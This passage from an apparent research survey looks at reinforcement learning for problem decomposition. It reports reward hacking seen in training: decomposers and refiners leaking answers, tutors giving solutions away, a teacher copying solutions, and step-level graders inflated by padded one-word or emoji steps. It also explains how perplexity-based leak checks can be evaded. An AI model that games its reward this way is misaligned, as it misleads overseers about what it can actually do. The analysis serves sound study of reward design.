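The last condition is easy to meet without useful subproblems. If the model ignores the subproblems and still solves the problem 40% of the time, at least one of eight independent attempts will succeed about 98% of the time (1 − 0.6⁸ ≈ 0.98), so worthless subproblems would almost always get the full reward. If the model succeeds alone only 10% of the time, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds falls to 57%, so the reward separates good splits from bad ones mainly on hard problems. Liang and colleagues had first used the average accuracy of the eight solutions as the reward,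 but the decomposer learned to solve the problem inside the subproblems, which is a form of answer leakage.

The table compares the method with ordinary reinforcement learning on step-by-step solutions. It shows the average percentage of single attempts that were correct on four sets of competition problems. The last row comes from a separate experiment that trained only on the 3,700 hardest problems and allowed longer answers.

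| Model | Before training, direct | Before training, with subproblems | After ordinary training | After divide-and-conquer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.6 | 0.4 | 8.2 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.7 | 40.2 | 37.5 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, hardest problems | – | 40.7 | 49.9 | 51.3 |

The headline gain is 8.6 percentage points, for Qwen3-4B, but much of it arises because ordinary training made the comparison model worse than it was at the start. Compared with the untrained model solving problems directly, the gain is 3.4 points. The experiment on the hardest problems is a fairer comparison, because ordinary training helped there too and used the same 32 attempts per problem. In that experiment, the advantage is 1.4 points for a single attempt and 4.7 points (81.6% against 76.9%) for getting at least one of 32 attempts right.

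These gains may not have come from the subproblem answers. Different subproblems also make the model try different approaches, which would help most when only one of many attempts has to succeed. Consistent with this, when Liang and colleagues fixed the total at 1,024 attempts, using more splits with fewer solutions each worked better. They also trained a version that used subproblems only for problems the model got right less than a quarter of the time. This model became more than 10% better at solving problems without subproblems, so at least some of the benefit doesn't depend on having them at test time. Training with irrelevant subproblems would help separate these explanations, but Liang and colleagues don't report doing this.

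### Subproblems that the model stopped working through

When Liang and colleagues set no minimum number of subproblems, the decomposer gradually stopped producing useful ones, and the model went back to solving the original problem directly. This is probably because skipping subproblems earned more reward from the start. The table above shows that both models did better without them before training.

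Requiring at least three subproblems keeps the decomposer writing them, but it doesn't make the solver use them. In the experiment on the hardest problems, the researchers measured how often solutions explicitly worked through the subproblems one by one. They also trained a version that earned a positive reward only if the final answer was correct and the solution contained the label of every subproblem except the last.

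| Version of Qwen3-4B | Solutions that follow the subproblem format | Correct on one attempt | At least one of 32 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.1% | 40.7% | 72.2% |
| Trained without the format rule | 42.6% | 51.3% | 81.6% |
| Trained with the format rule | 92.1% | 45.2% | 77.3% |

So the model became more accurate while it worked through the subproblems less often, and forcing it to work through them lowered its score by 6.1 points. Liang and colleagues attribute this to an "alignment tax", a loss of ability from training a model to follow strict instructions. The rule also treated a correct solution without labels the same as a wrong answer, which discouraged some good solutions. Either explanation could account for the lower score even if working through the subproblems is not harmful in itself.

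The format figures are weak evidence about dependence because a label only shows that the solution mentions a subproblem. In one of the paper's examples, the problem gives three equations in positive numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and asks for *m* + *n*, where *m*/*n* is the sum of the three numbers in lowest terms. The first of five subproblems asks only for the equations in a different form. Under that heading, the model rewrites the equations, solves them, checks the result and reaches the final answer, 55. It then says that "this seems to directly solve the problem" and fills in the other four headings anyway, with comments about uniqueness and possible geometric interpretations.

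This solution has all five labels, so it would pass the format check. The later subproblem answers are correct, but only because the model copied them from a finished solution. Correct subproblem answers would still occur together with correct final answers, as Lemma 2.1 predicts, but here the subproblem answers come from the finished solution instead of leading to it.

The measure can also err in the other direction, because a solver can follow the plan in the subproblems without writing their labels. The model could read all five subproblems before it began, and it solved the equations by substituting new variables, as the second one suggests. Chen and colleagues rely on this kind of guidance. The fall from 72.1% to 42.6% is therefore a warning sign, but we can't tell from it how many solutions bypassed the subproblems.

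### Rewarding proofs for keeping to their plan

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) had the opposite experience with a similar rule in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*. Their model writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. It first reasons in ordinary language and plans a series of lemmas, or intermediate results, and then writes the formal proof. During reinforcement learning, each proof earned 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not. The proofs often departed from the planned lemmas, so early in training the researchers added a consistency reward that penalized proofs that left out any planned lemma.

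They report that this improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems that need several steps. But the main text doesn't give accuracy figures with and without the consistency reward, so the size of the effect is unknown. The model's best result, proving 88.9% of the problems in a standard test set with up to 8,192 attempts each, reflects the whole system rather than the reward alone. The model also did better when it reasoned before writing the proof (82.4% against 73.8% at 32 attempts), but the two modes were trained differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the reward's effect either.

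If the improvement is real, there are several plausible reasons why it didn't occur in the divide-and-conquer experiment. Lean has to accept the proof of every lemma in the final proof, so the model cannot meet the requirement with filler, whereas any text can follow a subproblem label. The plans were probably better as well. Before reinforcement learning, Ren and colleagues trained the model on problems that a smaller prover had failed to prove whole but for which it had proved every planned lemma, so those plans had already helped a solver do something it otherwise couldn't. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) reports consistently low success from prompting a model to split proofs into subgoals, which suggests that good plans aren't easy to get just by asking. Finally, Ren and colleagues applied the requirement only early in training, so the model could drop lemmas later if it found shorter proofs.

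Even here, Lean will accept a proof that establishes a lemma and never uses it, so including a lemma doesn't show that the proof depends on it.

### Measuring whether the answer depends on the subtasks

Editing or removing subtask answers is a more direct test of whether the final answer depends on them. Radhakrishnan and colleagues inserted mistakes into their model's reasoning, and also cut the reasoning short at each step and asked for the answer early. They had prompted the model to split questions but had not trained it to do so. They scored how much the cuts changed the answer. The score was 10.8 for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, only 11.7 when the model split the question within a single piece of text, and 20.5 when it answered each subquestion in a separate context.

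Separate contexts help because the solver never sees the original question, so it can't work out the final answer first and then fill in matching subanswers, as the model did in the problem about *a*, *b* and *c*. They also reduce the effect of other influences. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 21.3 points with step-by-step reasoning, by 29.1 with subquestions in a single context, and by only 9.2 with separate contexts. However, separate contexts lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 86.0% to 81.8%.

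But the recomposer still saw the original question and could answer it without the subanswers. With a few examples and no reasoning, the same model got 79.7% right, so the subanswers from separate contexts added only 2.1 points on average. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, calls this the question-solvability confound. If a model does about as well with only the question, an answer that stays the same when a step is corrupted shows little about how the model uses its steps. Garcia proposes first measuring accuracy with only the question, then interpreting the corruption test only if the reasoning clearly improves on that accuracy.

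Garcia also found that the test can exaggerate dependence. Corrupting the last third of a worked solution lowered the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, by 76 points when the solution ended with a line stating the answer. The drop was 4 points when Garcia removed that line and kept the rest of the reasoning, so the model had mostly been copying the line. This affects tests of decomposition because the last subtask is often the original question again, as when the fifth subproblem asks for *a* + *b* + *c*. Corrupting its answer may change the final answer even if the other four subtasks did nothing, so each position needs to be tested separately. Larger models copied much less. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer, models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer in 63–100% of cases, and one with 32 billion did so in about 1%.

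Corruption tests can also understate how much the final answer depends on the sub-solutions when the recomposer checks its inputs. The prompt in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) explicitly allows the merging model to fix mistakes in the sub-solutions. If someone changes the count of multiples from 33 to 32 and the recomposer still returns 4,950, it may have ignored the count or noticed the error. *Project Ariadne* (2026) contradicts one step and lets the agent redo all the later ones, so the agent has even more chances to recover.

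One way to check whether final answers depend on the subtasks is to compare accuracy with correct subanswers, with only the subquestions, and with neither. In *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step course problems, adding one correct intermediate answer helped models more than adding only the corresponding subquestion. The single answer helped nearly as much as a long series of earlier subquestions without answers. If correct subanswers don't help a trained system more than the subquestions alone, its subtasks are at most hints.

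When separate agents do the subtasks, researchers can remove one agent and run the system again. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared this leave-one-out test with methods that try many combinations of missing agents. Leave-one-out identified the most important agents about as well and cost between 2.2 and 11.9 times less. However, it can miss useful subtasks when they are redundant. If two subtasks both count the multiples of 3, removing either one doesn't change the final answer, although the recomposer needs one of them.

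To save compute, Lu and colleagues also tried replacing reruns with a language model that judges what would have happened without the agent. On PlanCraft, a planning benchmark based on the game Minecraft, the judges' predictions differed from the results of real reruns in 30–52% of cases. Most errors were predictions of success where the system failed, so such a judge would often label a necessary subtask useless. GPT-5.4, the stronger model, overestimated success more than GPT-5-mini did.

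### Making the reward depend on the subtasks

These measurements can also be part of the reward. *PCTD* (2026) trains a decomposer to split a request into subtasks so that a search program can find the right software tools. The reward is the improvement over searching with the original request, so the decomposer gets no reward for a split that leaves the search results unchanged.

With Group Relative Policy Optimization, however, subtracting a baseline like this does not change the advantages, because the algorithm already subtracts the average reward for each problem. If four splits earn 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the recomposer alone would succeed 60% of the time, subtracting the baseline gives 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and −0.6, but the advantages remain about +0.58 for the first three splits and −1.73 for the last. To change what the decomposer learns, the baseline has to differ between splits. It could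 be calculated, for instance, by rerunning each split with its own subtask answers removed.

*COLLATOR* (2026) comes closer to this. During training, it reruns an orchestration with changes to the agents' roles, capacities or dependencies on each other, and uses the differences to assign credit. This raised accuracy, and the agents used about 11% less text. Leaving out any one kind of change lowered accuracy. The reruns require extra compute, and a reward based on them would also give high scores to answer leakage, since removing a subtask that contains the finished answer harms the result most.

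Another option is to make the last step unable to solve the problem itself. Decugis and colleagues use a program that can only combine functions the solver wrote and test the results, trying up to 512 combinations per split. A decomposer could still put the whole solution into one function, but the solver would then have to write the complete program at once, which it struggles to do on hard problems. This approach is harder to apply to problems in ordinary language, where combining the answers usually requires some understanding of the question.

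### Withholding information from the main model

Video questions are a middle case, because the main agent can see part of the evidence and ask for the rest. *ParaVT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a version of Qwen3-VL-8B to answer questions about long videos. The main agent sees up to 64 frames from across the video and can request closer looks at several clips at once. Copies of the model each watch one clip and return a written summary. Only the main agent's text counts in training.

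After learning from demonstrations, the agent requested an average of 2.5 clips per attempt. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, this fell to zero by the seventh training step. The overview frames were often enough to answer the question, so requesting clips didn't consistently help. The subtasks disappeared, as they did in the divide-and-conquer experiment without a minimum number of subtasks. Serial collapse, the tendency of orchestrators to stop delegating, looks the same.

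Some of the decline that Yang and colleagues call reward hacking may be a formatting problem. The share of attempts with a complete and readable clip request fell from 47.4% to 18.2% within nine steps, and a request that the system can't read doesn't produce a clip. The model's average across six test scores barely changed, from 59.7% before this training to 59.9% after it.

The main defence against skipping is to vary the number of overview frames randomly from 4 to 64, using the same number for all eight attempts at a question. When the frames leave out something important, attempts in which the model requests the right clips receive more reward than those in which it doesn't. The full method also rewards correct formatting and well-formed clip requests. With it, the model still averaged 0.21 requests per attempt in training, and the average test score rose to 60.9%.

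Limiting the frames did not achieve this by itself. Without the reward for well-formed requests, the average fell to 0.04 requests per attempt and the test score fell to 59.7%. With the frame limits but without the formatting measures, the agent made 1.36 requests per attempt and scored 59.4%, so more requests did not mean better answers. These are single training runs, and differences of about a point could be chance. The training figures are also a poor guide to behaviour at test time, when the fully trained model requested clips for nearly every question.

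In another run, Yang and colleagues gave the model more demonstrations of parallel clip requests before reinforcement learning. The model started reinforcement learning more accurate but then made no requests during it. One explanation they suggest is that the stronger model could answer correctly even from the reduced number of frames. If so, developers would have to withhold more information as models improve.

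## Subquestions that give the answer away

If developers hide the original problem from the solver, bypassing becomes harder, but the solver then depends entirely on the decomposer's wording. A decomposer can earn its reward by working out the answer, 4,950, itself and asking, "What is 5,000 minus 50?" Any solver can do that subtraction without knowing that the problem was about multiples of 3. This is answer leakage, in which the wording of a subtask contains or nearly determines the final answer.

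Such a subtask passes the new-problem, swap and edit tests but is useless for oversight. A person can confirm that 5,000 minus 50 is 4,950 but can't tell where the two numbers came from.

### Computing the answer or copying it

A decomposer that sees only the problem has to solve it before it can leak the answer. If it always does this instead of splitting the problem, the whole system can't be right more often than the decomposer would be alone. Leaking is easy to mistake for useful decomposition when the solver is weaker than the decomposer, because the solver's accuracy still rises.

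*RLAD* (Qu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a system that trains one model to write hints for another. The hint writer's reward is the solver's average success with the hint, so a hint writer that solves the problem itself and puts the answer in the hint earns a high reward.

Other systems show the model the correct answer during training and ask it to write an explanation. The model can leak the answer by copying it into the explanation, without solving or explaining the problem. The reward it earns this way is not evidence of ability, and on a new problem without an answer it would have nothing to copy.

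A decomposer with access to the answer can leak it on every problem, while one that has to compute the answer can leak it only on problems it can solve. In the second case, the hardest problems have some protection.

### Where a good hint ends

ReQueR, a method from Zhou and colleagues, trains a model called a refiner to rewrite a problem before a frozen solver attempts it. The refiner usually produces one clearer question instead of a list of subtasks, so ReQueR is a borderline case of decomposition. In one example, the refiner produced a rewrite that turns the problem about multiples of 3 into the sum of an arithmetic series from 102 to 198 with a common difference of 3.

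The refiner has done two of the four subtasks here by finding the first and last multiples. The solver still has to count the terms, find their average and multiply. This seems more like help than leakage. But a refiner could go further and ask "What is 33 times 150?", which leaves only the last step, and then only a small change would turn that into "What is 5,000 minus 50?"

Researchers who train AI tutors have tried to define when help gives away the answer, because a tutor that does so teaches little. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) counts three things as leakage: stating the answer without authorization, revealing a decisive calculation, and narrowing the search so much that the learner no longer works out the key step. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) similarly bars a tutor from giving the solution or making the remaining work trivial.

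"What is 33 times 150?" breaks both rules. The series rewrite is harder to classify, because finding 102 and 198 was arguably the key step. These rules are also stricter than a decomposer needs. A tutor should leave the thinking to the student, but a decomposer has to do some of the thinking to choose a good split. It only needs to leave the solver a real share of the difficulty.

Qu and colleagues checked the hints from which their model first learned. They gave a model each hint without the problem, drew 16 answers, and confirmed that none was correct. "Find the first multiple of 3 in the range" would pass this check, and "What is 5,000 minus 50?" would fail. The check doesn't work for ReQueR, because a rewritten problem replaces the original and so has to contain everything the solver needs.

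### ReQueR's leak penalty

The refiner is Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. It first learned to imitate 6,144 rewrites, which gave it most of its practice in the required format. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on 2,048 mathematics problems, with eight rewrites per problem. It is never given the correct answer, so it can leak only what it has worked out itself.

The penalty relies on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options for each token. For a correct answer *y*\* with *L* tokens, a separate judge model that reads the text *q* has the perplexity

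$$\operatorname{PPL}(y^* \mid q) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\log P(y^* \mid q)\right)$$

The method computes this once for the original problem *x* and once for the rewrite *x*′. The penalty applies if the rewrite makes the answer more than five times as predictable:

$$R_{\text{leak}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \dfrac{\operatorname{PPL}(y^* \mid x)}{\operatorname{PPL}(y^* \mid x') + \epsilon} > 5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

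where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The refiner's total reward is 1 for a correct final answer, minus *R*<sub>leak</sub>.

The table works through the running example with invented probabilities. For simplicity, the judge gives each of the four digits in 4950 the same probability.

| Text that the judge reads | Probability of each digit (invented) | Perplexity | Ratio to the original | Penalty? |
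|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original problem | 0.10 | 10 | – | – |
| Sum the series from 102 to 198 in steps of 3 | 0.20 | 5 | 2 | No |
| What is 33 times 150? | 0.40 | 2.5 | 4 | No |
| What is 5,000 minus 50? | 0.95 | 1.05 | 9.5 | Yes |

A rewrite that triggers the penalty earns 0 if the solver is right and −1 if the solver is wrong. An honest rewrite earns 1 if the solver is right and 0 if it is wrong. So a detected leak that succeeds earns the same as an honest rewrite that fails. Suppose seven honest rewrites of a hard problem fail and the eighth succeeds by leaking. All eight earn 0, so training on them makes the leak neither more nor less likely. Training discourages a successful leak only when an honest rewrite of the same problem also succeeds.

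### Why the varied solvers don't prevent leaks

ReQueR's other safeguard is to train the refiner against a pool of solvers with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. This makes it harder for the refiner to score well with phrases that suit only one solver, which is the problem of degenerate subgoals. It doesn't prevent leaked answers, because those work with every solver in the pool.

The pool may even strengthen the incentive to leak answers, because leaked successes count toward moving a problem to a weaker solver. A weaker solver needs more help from a rewrite that doesn't leak the answer, but it can still copy a leaked one. The pool therefore needs to be used together with the penalty.

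### What happened without the penalty

Zhou and colleagues also trained a refiner without the leak penalty. Its accuracy on held-out validation problems rose quickly at first but declined late in training, which they interpret as reward hacking. Plausibly, the refiner increasingly wrote its own answers into the rewrites, and its wrong answers misled solvers that might have succeeded with a clearer question. The accuracy curve alone can't confirm this, since reinforcement learning can also become unstable for other reasons.

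The table shows final accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems for the full method and for versions without one component. Brackets show the difference from the full method in percentage points.

| Solver | Test | Full method | No leak penalty | No solver pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | MATH-500 | 54.40% | 53.78% (−0.62) | 52.12% (−2.28) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM-Plus | 61.57% | 59.42% (−2.15) | 54.85% (−6.72) |
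| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 54.00% | 53.28% (−0.72) | 48.15% (−5.85) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM-Plus | 71.76% | 70.05% (−1.71) | 68.32% (−3.44) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH-500 | 83.00% | 81.15% (−1.85) | 78.40% (−4.60) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | GSM-Plus | 85.43% | 83.82% (−1.61) | 82.95% (−2.48) |

Removing the pool hurt more than removing the penalty in every row, but another comparison suggests a smaller benefit from the pool. Across three tests and three solvers outside the pool, refiners trained with a single solver averaged 69.7% to 70.0%, and the refiner trained with the pool averaged 70.8%.

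All six differences for the penalty are in the same direction, but they are small and come from the same pair of refiners, so they are weaker evidence than six separate experiments would be.

### Leakage and its cost

These differences measure how removing the penalty changed accuracy, not how much the refiner leaked. Leaking a correct answer raises accuracy and leaking a wrong one lowers it, so a refiner could leak constantly and the difference could still be zero.

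Without the penalty, the smallest solver got 53.78% of MATH-500 right. Qwen3-1.7B gets 64.20% on the same test with no refiner, and the refiner is a larger model from the same family. If the refiner had regularly passed on correct answers, the smallest solver should have scored well above 53.78%. So by the end of training, the leaks were probably rare, often wrong, or too indirect for that solver to use.

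Gains by large solvers don't prove that the full method is free of leaks, because a small refiner can still be better at the problems than a large solver. ReQueR raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B across seven tests from 54.06% to 57.40%, but the refiner's base model, Qwen3-4B, is better at this kind of problem. When both models solved rewritten problems in another comparison, Qwen3-4B averaged 68.83% and Llama-3.1-70B averaged 65.55%. The gain for Qwen3-8B is better evidence because that model is stronger than Qwen3-4B, but the gain was only 1.74 points.

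Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, directly measured how often tutor models give away answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter tutor to guide a frozen student model through mathematics problems in conversation. The reward was the student's success rate after the conversation, minus a penalty if any judge model found that the tutor had leaked the answer or been unhelpful. A different model then judged how often the trained tutors gave away the solution on 500 new problems.

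| Tutor | Conversations that leaked the solution | Rise in the student's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 29.3% | 11.3 points |
| No penalty | 89.5% | 36.2 points |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 25.1% | 30.9 points |
| Penalty of 1.5 | 5.4% | 21.2 points |

Rewarding only the student's success tripled the rate of leaks, which is the clearest evidence here that a reward for the final answer teaches a model to give that answer away. The penalty reduced leaks, though a penalty of 1.0 left more (18.4%) than one of 0.75 (10.6%).

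Removing the penalty raised accuracy in this experiment and lowered it in ReQueR. The effect depends on whether the leaked answers are correct and whether the solver would have done better without them, so accuracy can't replace a count of leaks. Encouragingly, a penalty of 0.5 removed most of the leaks and reduced the student's improvement by only 5.3 points, so the tutor could also help without leaking answers.

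An easier way to count leaks is to search the text for the final answer. *GRASP* (2026) does this for plans that language models write before solving a task. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, 145 plans from the rival method PlanGEN contained the answer, compared with 31 from GRASP. Disqualifying the leaking plans cut PlanGEN's accuracy to 27.1% and left GRASP's at 55.7%.

A text search for the answer misses "What is 5,000 minus 50?" and can also flag plans that don't give the answer away. For example, when ReQueR's refiner rewrote a problem about powers of the imaginary unit *i*, it added the rule that the powers repeat in a cycle of four: 1, *i*, −1, −*i*. The answer, *i*, appears in this list, but the solver still has to work out where each power falls in the cycle.

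Even an imprecise search for leaked answers can set an upper limit on how much they matter. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) found that plans raised one model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 11.6 points. Plans that contained the answer's number anywhere, even by coincidence, could explain at most 1.4 of those points. This limit covers only answers stated as numbers and does not account for plans that give a subtraction that leads to the answer.

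### Limits of the perplexity check

Perplexity detects paraphrased answers better than a text search does. Zhou and colleagues tested it on a problem whose answer, the number of real roots of an equation, is 7. The judge's perplexity for this answer was 35.81 with the original problem. It fell to 2.05 (a ratio of 17.5) when they added that the answer equals 2³ − 1, and to 1.10 (a ratio of 32.6) when they wrote the answer as "seven". Both ratios are far above the threshold of 5.

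But the check needs the correct answer. Developers can use it in training, where they have reference answers, but not to monitor the refiner on problems that nobody has solved.

A good hint also makes the answer more predictable, so the threshold separates large changes in predictability from small ones rather than leaks from legitimate help. To choose the threshold, Zhou and colleagues built a test set of legitimate rewrites and rewrites into which they had inserted leaks. At a threshold of 4, the check caught 87.3% of the leaks, and 96.7% of the rewrites it flagged were leaks. At 10, it flagged almost no legitimate rewrites but missed half of the leaks. A threshold of 5 gave the best balance.

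These leaks did not come from a refiner trained to avoid the penalty, so the check may catch a smaller share of the leaks that arise in training. Indirect hints are the most likely to stay below the threshold. The judge predicts the answer without reasoning first, while the solver can reason at length, so a rewrite can leave the solver only a few easy steps without the judge detecting a leak, as "What is 33 times 150?" did in the invented example. More generally, text that a model has optimised can carry information that a checker misses.

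The formula also can't penalize any rewrite, however blatant the leak, if the judge's starting perplexity is below 5. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so the ratio can't exceed that starting value. Zhou and colleagues point out that the check doesn't wrongly flag a rewrite of "What is 1+1?", where the starting perplexity is 1.26, but it would also miss a rewrite that did leak the answer. The same would apply to many yes-or-no questions, since a judge that gives each answer a probability of one half has a perplexity of only 2.

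The exact threshold made little difference to accuracy. Refiners trained with thresholds of 2, 3, 5 and 7 averaged between 66.7% and 67.6% across five tests and five solvers. This suggests that a strict threshold doesn't block many useful rewrites. Like the earlier accuracy differences, these averages don't measure leakage, so they don't show that all four refiners leaked equally little.

*The Assistance Dilemma* instead uses a language model as the judge and gives a reward only if there are no leaks, rather than weighing leaks against success. Such a judge can assess how much work remains, which perplexity measures only roughly. Zhou and colleagues avoided such judges because they considered them slow and unstable.

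### Rewarding one success in several attempts

Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the decomposer's incentive to leak the answer, rather than detect leaks. Their method, A²D, gives the decomposer's subquestions and the original problem to a solver, which makes several attempts. The decomposer earns a reward of 1 if its output passes a format check and at least one attempt is correct. They also prompt the decomposer to write only subquestions, without reasoning or solutions.

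Rewarding the model when at least one of the solver's attempts succeeds can reduce the benefit of leaking the answer. Suppose the solver makes eight attempts and an honest split gives each a 30% chance of success (both numbers are invented). The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. Leaking the correct answer in a subquestion would raise this to nearly 100%, a gain of about 6 points. If the reward were the average success rate of the attempts, the same leak would raise it from 30% to nearly 100%.

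Leaking the answer still raises the reward on problems where an honest split rarely leads to success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an honest split earns the reward only about 8% of the time. However, the decomposer and the solver in A²D start as the same model, so the decomposer can rarely compute the answer to those problems either. In ReQueR, the refiner is much stronger than the smallest solver, so it can gain reward by leaking the answer to any problem that it can solve but the solver can't.

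The drawback is the same as with Liang and colleagues' reward. When at least one of several attempts is already likely to succeed, the decomposer has little incentive to write useful subquestions, or any other particular kind.

Chen and colleagues searched the trained decomposer's subquestions for phrases such as "Answer:" and "Answer is" and found none. This is weak evidence that the subquestions don't give the answer away, as one of their own examples shows. In a class of 50 students, 28 take part in a mathematics competition, 21 are in the science club and 6 do neither, and the problem asks how many do both. A decomposer trained without the format check and with a reward for single-attempt success put an entire solution into its subquestion. It subtracted 6 from 50 to get 44, then subtracted 44 from 49 (28 + 21) and concluded that 5 students do both. The printed text of this subquestion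 contains neither of the two phrases.

The length of the subquestions is more reassuring, because even the longest output had only 167 tokens. That leaves little room for a full solution to a competition problem, although a bare answer would fit easily. For the problem about the students, the trained decomposer's subquestions covered only how to apply set theory to the information and how to set up equations from it. They give away none of the solution, but they are so general that they barely divide the problem.

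The trained decomposer's subquestions still seem to help. When the solver made several attempts per problem, it solved an average of 38.2% with them, compared with 34.2% using the untrained model's subquestions and 35.3% using those from the decomposer that leaked a solution. A complete solution commits the solver to one approach, which hurts if that approach is wrong. But the decomposer that leaked the solution differed from the full version in both its reward and its format check, so we can't tell from this example which change led to the leak.

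### Teachers that already have the solution

In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) trained a "teacher" model that receives each problem with its solution and writes an explanation connecting the two. Student models later train on these explanations and then attempt new problems on their own. The method shows how a reward can discourage leaks when copying the solution takes no effort, although it doesn't involve decomposition.

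The teacher's reward is

$$r = r^{\text{SS}} - \lambda\, r^{\text{KL}}$$

The first term is high if a student model that reads the problem and the explanation gives the correct solution a high probability. The teacher could maximise this term by repeating the solution in its explanation. The second term compares the teacher's predictions for each token of the explanation, made with access to the solution, with the student's, made from only the problem and the explanation so far. The number λ sets the weight of the second term.

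Suppose, with invented probabilities, that an explanation of the sum begins with "4,950". The teacher, which is given the answer, might assign this opening a probability of 0.9, and the student 0.001. If we treat all other continuations as one, the divergence between the two predictions is about 5.9. If the explanation instead begins by giving 102 as the first multiple, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.6, and the divergence about 0.23. Once the explanation has reached 33 times 150, the student also assigns 4,950 a high probability, so the teacher is penalized much less for stating the answer there than at the start.

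Both terms combine an average over tokens with the single worst token, so that one large leap still counts against the teacher even in a long explanation. When Cetin and colleagues removed the worst-token part, the teacher's explanations were almost twice as long as those in the comparison data and repeated many steps.

Without the second term, the teacher learned to repeat the solution. The table gives the students' average accuracy on three sets of mathematics and science problems.

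| Explanations used to train the student | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the student before training) | 39.17% |
| From the teacher without the second term | 34.10% |
| From the teacher with the full reward | 49.50% |

The 15.4-point difference is much larger than any that ReQueR's penalty produced, and its cause is easier to identify because the published example shows the copied solution. The harm is also easier to see because the students take the test without the teacher, whereas ReQueR's refiner is still there at test time and can keep supplying answers.

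Developers could adapt the second term to a decomposer by penalizing wording that the solver would find very improbable given only the problem. This would discourage "5,000 minus 50", since nothing in the problem suggests those numbers. But it would also penalize a suggestion to add the numbers from 34 to 66 and triple the result, if the solver would not have thought of it. Cetin and colleagues recognize that some hard but necessary steps are improbable from the student's point of view. Those may be the most valuable steps for a decomposer to supply.

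## Inflating the scores that subtask graders give

If a grader scores individual subtasks, a decomposer can raise its reward without leaking anything. It can split one step into many, add trivial or repeated subtasks, leave out subtasks the solver might get wrong, or choose wording that a model grader happens to score highly.

Developers accept this risk because subtask scores carry more information than a final-answer reward. If the solver miscounts the multiples of 3, a final-answer reward of 0 makes all four subtasks less probable, while a grader that detects the miscount lowers only that subtask's score. Even if the solver never gets a problem right, different splits of it can receive different subtask scores, so the decomposer can still learn from that problem.

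Most of these habits also have legitimate uses. Splitting a count into "subtract 102 from 198", "divide by 3" and "add 1" may help a solver that would otherwise forget to add 1. Asking the same question twice can expose a careless answer. These habits become reward hacking when training makes them more common because they score well, even though the solver gets no more problems right.

### Ways to combine the scores

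Suppose a grader gives each subtask a score between 0 and 1, and the reward is the sum of the scores. A split into four good subtasks that score 0.9 each earns 3.6. A padded split has eleven trivial subtasks, such as checking that 102 is even, that score 0.99 each, and one wrong subtask that scores 0.2. It earns 11 × 0.99 + 0.2 = 11.09, about three times as much. If the reward is the lowest score instead, the good split earns 0.9 and the padded one earns 0.2.

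The table adds three other rules and a third split, which has a single trivial subtask. The discounted sum multiplies the *k*-th score by 0.9^*k*, as LM² did with its verifier's scores, and the wrong subtask comes last.

| Rule | Four good subtasks | Eleven trivial, one wrong | One trivial subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.60 | 11.09 | 0.99 |
| Discounted sum | 2.79 | 6.17 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
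| Product | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.99 |

The good split doesn't come first under any of the five rules.

Discounting the scores of later subtasks limits the gain from padding, because the weights 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on never add up to more than 9. But the decomposer then gains by putting easy subtasks first, where they count for more, and hard ones last. Averaging the scores removes the gain from length alone, but trivial subtasks can still partly offset a bad score.

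The product overcorrects. Every score below 1 lowers it, so it penalizes good subtasks as well as padding. A decomposer that passed the whole problem to the solver as one subtask would beat the good split if that subtask scored more than 0.66.

If the reward is the minimum subtask score, adding the eleven trivial subtasks to the four good ones doesn't change it. The hardest subtask usually sets the reward, so the decomposer can usually score higher by leaving it out. A grader that sees one subtask at a time can't detect that one is missing, so the usual remedy is to reward the final answer too.

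### Rewarding every step

The clearest evidence from training involves single models that write out solutions step by step, rather than separate decomposers. The grader in these experiments is usually a process reward model, which reads a solution up to a given step and estimates whether that step is correct.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. The model earned 5 for a correct final answer, plus up to 1 for each step, as scored by a process reward model. To train the reward model, they had another model continue each partial solution eight times, and labelled the latest step correct if at least one continuation reached the right answer.

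This labelling method probably made padding easy. An empty or repeated step doesn't damage the solution so far, so the continuations can still succeed and the step counts as correct. During reinforcement learning, the model began to write many very short steps. On a question about the tenth term of a sequence, "Understand pattern." scored 0.98 and "Solve." scored 0.93. Later steps shrank to a single word or an emoji and scored 0.12 to 0.20, but they still added to the total. The solution received a reward of 146.42, more than 29 times the reward for a correct answer.

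The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. The untreated step scores did so much damage that the researchers reported the result after the first epoch (one pass through the training problems).

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% |
| Final answer only | 30.58% |
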